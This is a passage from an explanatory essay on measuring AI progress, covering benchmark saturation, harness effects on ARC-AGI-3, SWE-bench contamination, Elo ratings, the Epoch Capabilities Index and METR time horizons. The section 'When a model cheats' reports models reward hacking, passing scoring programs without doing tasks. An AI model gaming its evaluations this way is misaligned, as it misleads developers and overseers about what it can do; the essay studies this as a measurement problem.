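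That growth has since slowed. According to Kyu, chip sales grew 4.8 per cent a year between 1996 and 2016, while the cost of a new factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion by 2015. At those rates, the cost of a factory as a share of the industry's sales doubles every five to six years. Most companies stopped trying to keep up and left manufacturing to foundries. The roadmap still gave a date for the next generation, but fewer and fewer companies could afford to meet it.

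Planning can explain why thousands of separate products were ready at about the same time, and perhaps why growth stayed steady for longer than it otherwise would have, but not why the trend began, why it was exponential, or where the money came from. Planning also worked only because the transistor count was a suitable target. Separate companies could divide the work of raising it, and a company that hit its targets usually got a cheaper chip to sell, so it had a reason to pursue the goal even though nobody enforced it. The nanometre labels on manufacturing processes were a worse target because chip makers could move to a smaller number with little gain in density, much as an AI developer can sometimes raise a test score without improving the system in other ways. Chip makers could raise the transistor count only by putting more transistors on the chip, even if some of those went into cache.

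## Can benchmark scores or capability indices measure AI progress in fixed units?

AI developers announce new models with benchmark scores, much as chip makers once announced transistor counts. Most of these scores are percentages calculated from a count of correct answers. People plot the scores over time and look for slopes, speed-ups and turning points. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that such analysis means nothing unless the scores have natural units, and that most don't. *AI Measurement Science*, a text from Stanford University, criticizes "scores without scales".

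Suppose a test has 10 easy questions, 70 of medium difficulty and 20 hard ones. If a model that can answer only the easy questions improves slightly, but enough to answer the medium ones, its score jumps from 10 to 80 per cent. The next model may improve just as much and still score 80 per cent, because it can't answer the hard questions. The size of each jump depends on the mix of questions, which the test's designer chose.

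### Percentages run out

A percentage also can't go above 100, and in practice scores often stop lower. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and two later versions reached 88.7 in 2024 and 90.2 in 2025. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93.

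Scores rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but by only 3.8 points over the next two years, because the test left almost no room for higher scores. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that it tends to happen within one to three years.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs, saturated faster than that. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the best score as about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two tests weren't quite the same, because Epoch had since corrected errors in the benchmark and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even a far better model could now score at most 2.4 points higher than Astra.

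When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam replaced MMLU for many purposes, and the best score on it rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent by April 2026. Lee points out that the new exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but nobody can tell how much harder from the scores alone. Chip makers never had this problem, because a transistor adds one to the count on an old chip or a new one.

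### One model, two scores

Testing a model on a long task requires software, called a harness, that passes the model each new piece of information and records what has happened so far. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, which a model has to work out by playing. The fewer actions the model needs compared with people, the higher its score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent under one harness and 99.9 per cent under the other.

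The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. Each model has a setting for how much it reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
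|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affects the model's score with the adapter, but without it scores vary by 45 points across settings, and the model scores higher with no extra reasoning than with a little.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but later results from ARC Prize support its point that the settings matter a great deal.

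Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 on the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7 on the Standard harness, about 8 times Sol's score, rather than the nearly 13 times that the mixed comparison implies.

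When a package contains several chips, its transistor count also depends on what is included, but people who agree on that get the same number. People who agree on a harness also get roughly the same benchmark score, but they still don't know how much of it is due to the model rather than the harness.

### When the test becomes the target

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the original fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden automated tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers across the industry used it to show progress in coding.

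By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI investigated. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that one of its older models did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of these problems were faulty. Most of the faulty tests were too narrow, for example because they required a function to have a name that the problem description didn't mention. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

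That is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, so a developer whose model scored 80.9 per cent could honestly gain less than three more points. The limit could be lower, since the engineers did not review the other 362 problems.

The second fault was contamination, meaning that a model is trained on the test. The code projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, including models from Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

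These examples show that the models remembered some answers, but not how much of their scores came from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 provides a better clue, because it solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. A model might have solved some by a lucky guess, but OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and it stopped reporting those scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

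This can happen without anyone cheating. Developers can also deliberately train on questions similar to those in a test. In both cases, the score rises faster than the ability the test was meant to measure. Chip makers who aimed for a higher transistor count at least got more transistors, and even the ones in cache made programs run faster. On SWE-bench Verified, a model can gain points by reproducing a memorized fix, which doesn't help a programmer with a new bug.

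### Turning wins into odds

Chess has a rating system that avoids some of these problems. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, summarises a player's results against other players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A beats B, leaving out draws, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, or odds of 1.78 to 1, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Each additional 120 points doubles the odds, so a gap of a given size gives the same odds anywhere on the scale.

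Elo ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. But a player's strength, defined as 10^(R/400) where R is the rating, does have a true zero. A player with zero strength loses to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Gregory Lewis accepts strength as a real ratio scale of winning odds in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

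Some websites rate AI models the same way, by asking people which of two models gave the better answer. Researchers could also treat a benchmark as an opponent and count each right answer as a win. A model that gets 6 out of 10 questions right has odds of 1.5 (6 wins to 4 losses), and one that gets 4 right has odds of 0.67, so the first would be rated 2.25 times as strong as the second.

Few people would say that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Lewis explains that the method works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it, whereas most work has no opponent. A model that wins 99.9 per cent of coding contests against another has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that does not make it 1,000 times better at writing software.

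The odds also depend on the judge, so a rating based on what users prefer depends on how well users can tell good answers from bad. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can spot differences of 1 per cent will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 per cent will often hire Bob. Alice's rating is much higher with the first employer, though neither worker has changed.

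### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt to get round saturation. Epoch estimates one number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks, including old and easy ones. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. It resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing that, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, predicts the chance of a right answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The formula is

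score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the score is 50 per cent.

To go from a score back to capability, the formula has to run in reverse:

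α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88 per cent has odds of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so the model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27 per cent has odds of 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, whose logarithm is about −1, so it is 1 unit below. The two models are 3 units apart. On a benchmark with α = 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

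Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them along with the capabilities, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Old and new benchmarks can still be compared through models tested on both.

The formula doesn't determine the zero or the unit. Adding the same amount to every C and every D doesn't change any predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

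GPT-5's score is 35 to 46 per cent higher than Claude's on one scale and 15 per cent higher on the other. Because the percentage depends on the scale, the index has no doubling time, only a rate in points a year. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which is 13 to 16 points on the published scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rate at about 15 points a year.

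Unlike the number of transistors in Intel's 1971 processor, Epoch's value for an old model can also change. Epoch re-estimates all its values when it adds new results, so a model's value may shift even if nobody has tested it since.

### How the assumed curve sets the spacing

A one-point gain is the same size everywhere on the index only if the logistic curve is the right one. The right curve could instead be another S-shaped curve, such as one based on the normal distribution, or a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The table shows the size of three gains on one benchmark under each curve, with the gain from 27 to 50 per cent set to 1.

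| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The curves roughly agree in the middle, but near the top they differ by a factor of five in how much the last gain is worth, and the same happens near the bottom. New models often score near the top on old benchmarks and near the bottom on the hardest new ones.

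Lewis recounts that chess rating officials moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI scores are too few, and too noisy at the extremes, to settle the choice of curve in this way. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line and a logistic curve fitted almost equally well, accounting for about 87 and 86 per cent of the variation respectively.

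Lewis doesn't think the choice between curves matters much for the long trend. He replaced each model's index value with its rank, which removes all information about spacing, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between value and rank. This is only limited reassurance, because rank is a bad measure of progress. A company that released a hundred small upgrades would climb a hundred places, even if it ended up with the same model that one large upgrade would have produced.

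He is more worried that Epoch uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, varying only the slope and difficulty. There is no obvious reason why scores on a physics test and a computer-use test should rise with capability in exactly the same pattern. If each benchmark can have its own shape, someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the curves of the harder tests to match, and fit the data just as well, so only the order of the models would be certain.

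Even with one curve shape, the effect of a unit of capability depends on the benchmark's slope. One unit multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. If all the slopes were equal, a unit would always multiply the odds by the same factor, as an Elo point does. But Epoch would have to discard many benchmarks to get equal slopes, and the unit would still only measure how well models answer benchmark questions.

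### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, about 1.95 times as fast. The speed-up came shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

To check their method, they ran it on synthetic data in which progress never sped up. It reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent when the data were noisy. They had also decided to count a change as an acceleration only if the rate at least doubled, and the increase in the real data fell just short of that. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look further.

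Lewis proposes another explanation, that the benchmarks changed. Around the same time, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models always gain one unit a year in factual knowledge and three in reasoning. An index that weights the two equally rises 2 units a year. If newer tests make the index three-quarters reasoning, it rises 2.5. Progress appears to speed up by a quarter, though the models are improving at the same pace.

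His evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that Epoch uses to limit extreme values. He notes that the acceleration does not appear on WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, but does appear in a set of mathematics tests and in time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. He thinks time horizons may have a similar problem.

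Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. If the logistic curve is right for every test, the formula already corrects for steeper slopes, and the acceleration could be real. Older tests might also seem to have shallow slopes only because most models that took them scored near the top. He did not refit the index to older or newer benchmarks alone, reasoning that with even fewer scores the bend might disappear even if it was real.

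A related weakness is that Ho and colleagues assume one number describes a model, which they acknowledge is false. Anthropic's models did better on coding than the formula predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The *ADELE technical blog* lists three studies that looked for the separate abilities behind AI scores and found three, one and two, respectively. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the models studied. An index with one number has to put some weight on each ability, and the choice of benchmarks sets the weights, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence.

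### Could any scale do better?

Lewis's larger argument applies to any measure of general capability. A test score measures what people care about only indirectly. A score on a mathematics test, for example, is evidence of how well a model answers mathematics questions, which is in turn evidence of how good it is at mathematics. If both relationships are loose, a higher score still suggests a better model, but both have to be almost exact to tell how much better the model is.

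Running speed meets this standard, because somebody who takes twice as long over 100 metres is roughly half as fast. Football ability doesn't, because no formula turns speed and stamina into a number for how good a footballer is, even though both help and have proper units. For AI, the link between success rate and usefulness may also depend on the job. An autopilot that is right 99 per cent of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a per cent, whereas a system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1 per cent of its attempts is already extraordinary.

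Epoch AI says that a single value of its index means nothing by itself and that the scale is arbitrary. But it claims that the scale is linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

One argument for Epoch's index is that the best models' values rise in a fairly straight line over time, although the formula contains no dates. The fitted numbers also account, on average, for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. A meaningless scale would be unlikely to do either. But researchers write benchmarks to be slightly too hard for current models, so the tests get harder as models improve, which could help to produce the straight line. The good fit is evidence that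 one number can summarise test scores, but it doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal.

According to Ho and colleagues, the gap on the index from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had been less impressed by it. They suggest that people noticed the second gap less because many other models came out in between, or that the estimates for early models are poor. Both are plausible. Lewis thinks the simplest explanation is that equal steps on the index never matched equal steps in anything else. The published index now starts in 2023, at about the time of GPT-4, so it no longer allows this comparison.

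Lewis doesn't claim that the problem is permanent. Early thermometers had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways, so the two kinds of thermometer gave different readings, and for a long time nobody could tell which was right. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that gave a scale independent of any liquid. AI has no such theory yet, and its measures differ far more than the thermometers did. The index rises in a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially.

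He also concedes that people can often compare large gaps without a unit. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. The index can probably support similar claims, such as that models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than between two releases a few months apart. A claim that progress became 1.95 times as fast is much harder to support, because the change in the slopes of the tests is about as large as the acceleration.

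### The six properties

The table compares the three measures with the properties that made the transistor count useful.

| Property | Percentage score | Elo rating | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two observers get the same number | only with the same harness | only with the same opponents and judges | only with the same data and curve |
| Adds up, and splits into causes | right answers add, but are unequal | gaps add as odds; no split | gaps add if the curve is right; rough split |
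| Engineers can raise it on purpose | yes, sometimes without improving the model | yes | yes, through the tests behind it |
| Tracks cost | no | no | no |
| Tracks performance | yes, until it saturates | yes, against the same opponents | yes, on broad sets of tests |
| Works as a shared target | poorly | poorly, if judges are easy to please | better, since it uses many tests |

Nothing ties any of the three measures to price the way the cost of silicon did for transistor density. Ho and colleagues note that their formula leaves out price and speed. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098, so a higher score can go with a lower cost. Other models may reach high scores by using far more computing.

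The index works best as a target, because training for one benchmark moves it only a little. Epoch also runs some of the tests itself, which limits how much developers can gain by reporting only their best results. But Epoch warns that some developers, especially those that let anyone download their models, appear to train for benchmarks more aggressively than others.

To guide work, a target also has to be divisible into separate jobs, as the planned transistor counts were in the chip roadmaps. Ho and colleagues attributed about 0.3 of the index's 0.55-unit annual growth to better training methods and the rest to more computing, but the share for better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A planner who wanted another 15 points next year would not know whether to spend mostly on researchers or on machines.

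## Is the length of task an AI can complete a better unit?

An hour is a unit everyone understands, unlike an index point, which has meaning only in relation to the tests behind it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to use hours as the unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

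### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a program can score. Sixty-six take a person a few seconds, such as picking the one script from a list of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

They then timed people with an average of about five years of relevant experience on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

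Each model attempted each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to the decline:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is the same S-shaped curve Epoch uses for its index, but here the difficulty of a task comes from human working time instead of the models' scores. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent.

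Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours, and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's predicted chance of completing it is σ(1.2), or 77 per cent.

| Task length | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 2.3 shorter | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 longer | 23% |

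The first row is the model's 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. The gap between 48 minutes and the 50% horizon of 4 hours is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 4 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 4 hours.

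### A straight line on a log scale

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had one of about 12 hours. The horizons of the best models fall close to a straight line when plotted against release date on a logarithmic axis.

Among measures of AI progress, task length looks the most like Moore's law. Time has a true zero, so a doubling of task length has a definite meaning. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the length of task an AI can complete doubled about 14 times in seven years, close to the 16 doublings in Moore's record from 1959 to 1975. Growth that large is clear even if individual estimates are disputed by a factor of two.

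The rate of growth is less settled. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster growth among recent models.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 207 days | ×3.4 |
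| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | ×17 |

Most later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January results, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

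The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A horizon of 167 working hours, about a month of full-time work, is 3.8 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. Models would reach it around January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, around May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and around April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

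METR found that an exponential fitted the trend across models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because a small change in early data can greatly shift the predicted ceiling.

### Too few long tasks

Anyone with a microscope and enough time can count the transistors on a chip, however many there are. But measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks longer than the model can reliably complete, and people who can be timed completing them.

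METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The January update had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long humans took for only five. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

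With β at 0.6 again, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 hours for a model that succeeds on 55 per cent of 16-hour tasks, about 79 hours for one that succeeds on 80 per cent, and about 200 hours for one that succeeds on 90 per cent. With only ten tasks of that length, one more success adds ten points, so a single task could more than double the estimated horizon. The curve now crosses 50 per cent at lengths where there are no tasks.

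*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule for fitting the trend and omits any model with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids bad data, but it leaves the best models out of a trend meant to describe them. Dropping only high values can also make growth look slower than it is.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But the lengths of the new long tasks are estimated rather than timed, so part of the old problem remains. Newsroom America also gives the original plot's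 doubling time as four months, although Kwa and colleagues had reported seven.

### When a model cheats

A model may get a passing score from a scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs by keyword, with other language models, and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

The way METR counts runs in which a model cheats can change its estimate greatly. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

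A run in which the model cheats could be counted as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task, or left out, because it might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. The choice would hardly matter for a 10-minute task, because there are many other tasks of similar length. It matters for GPT-5.6 Sol because so few tasks are long enough to test it.

### Whose hours?

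The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in task length, or 16 to 29 months of progress at the 2025 rate. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as work that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

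This weakness affects the trend less than the individual numbers. If contractors always took ten times as long as maintainers, timing contractors instead would multiply every horizon by ten but leave the doubling time unchanged, as switching from hours to minutes would.

If the ratio between the two groups varies with the length of the task, the measured growth rate can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task times are estimates for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates are especially low for the easy tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

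*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, tested how much such choices matter. METR treats each task's length as exact and ignores failed human attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error in task length as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

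It is still untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would be too long. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that a horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity like a transistor count. The two Berkeley statisticians re-examined METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. For 29 per cent of those tasks, the human time was estimated by an expert rather than measured.

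METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range. But tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models.

Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mostly from the period around GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error.

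They don't dispute the exponential trend. The formula contains no release dates, so it doesn't force the best models onto a straight line. But they see no reason to expect tasks of several days to follow the pattern of tasks of several hours. If difficulty again rises little with length over some range, the horizon could leap with little real improvement. It could also stall while models kept getting better, if difficulty rises steeply.

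In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis suspects that the faster growth since 2024 comes partly from the mix of tasks. METR's set combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and he thinks the longer ones show larger differences between models. If a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish it 61 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish it only 36 per cent of the time. Progress would then seem to speed up when the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, as they did around 2024.

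He supports this by showing that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25 per cent if the data are altered so that it passes all the short tasks it had failed. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. On a sound scale, doing better on some tasks and no worse on any other should not lower the result.

### What if the exponential belongs to people?

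Lewis's more basic objection is to treating capability as proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that assumption, the 426-minute gain between them was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the gain was 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe of a minor upgrade.

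The same arithmetic applies to transistors. When a count more than doubles, the new chip adds more transistors than the old one had. That seems reasonable because the extra transistors exist and can be counted, whereas taking the horizon literally seems absurd because few people believe that an AI with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

Lewis proposes that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty. A slightly harder problem may take someone several times as long, and a problem well beyond them may take weeks or years. Studies of test questions fit this idea, because people's completion times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. If Lewis is right, a model that improves by equal steps will pass tasks whose human times grow exponentially, and the exponential on METR's graph comes from how human working time increases with difficulty.

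METR's own data are at least consistent with this. Lewis found that each extra 6 percentage points on the whole set of tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. So the share of tasks completed has risen roughly linearly while the horizon has grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen linearly over the same years.

He doesn't claim to have shown that the straight line is correct, since the numbers fit both. He also allows that time may be the right unit after all, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Twice as many hours may be worth twice as much to somebody who wants to know what work an AI can take over, but the hours don't establish how much better the AI has become.

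### Shannon, Amundsen and the shared unit

Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubts that time can measure different kinds of difficulty on one scale. Digging a canal by hand, factoring enormous numbers and persuading a hostile leader to end a war are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

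Restricting the measure to software still leaves a wide range of work, from building a web page to inventing a new kind of AI model. METR's tasks also all have precise instructions and answers that a program can check. Scholl argues that such problems tend to be easier and that developers can train models directly on them, so scores will overstate what models can do on other work.

A co-author of METR's paper replied to Scholl's post, objecting to his account of the paper's checks, and Scholl agreed to correct part of it. Another commenter compared the trend with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its prediction errors, which were useful before anybody could explain them. On that view, a measure can predict without being coherent. Scholl accepts this in principle, and mentions a puzzle test for people that predicts far more than its contents suggest, but he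 thinks the evidence for horizons is weak.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports using time as a common measure and argues that the clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real. But it also notes that some simple spatial reasoning tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, while other tasks would take people extremely long and AI very little time.

The evidence supports Scholl more clearly on the level of the horizon than on its growth. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR later found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially but differed widely in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders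 of magnitude.

For its November update, METR tested models on even less tidy tasks. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares horizons at 80 per cent success with company data on real work. Horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to the essay, OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. This challenges the trend as well as the level, though it rests on a few months of data from companies that define and measure their own tasks.

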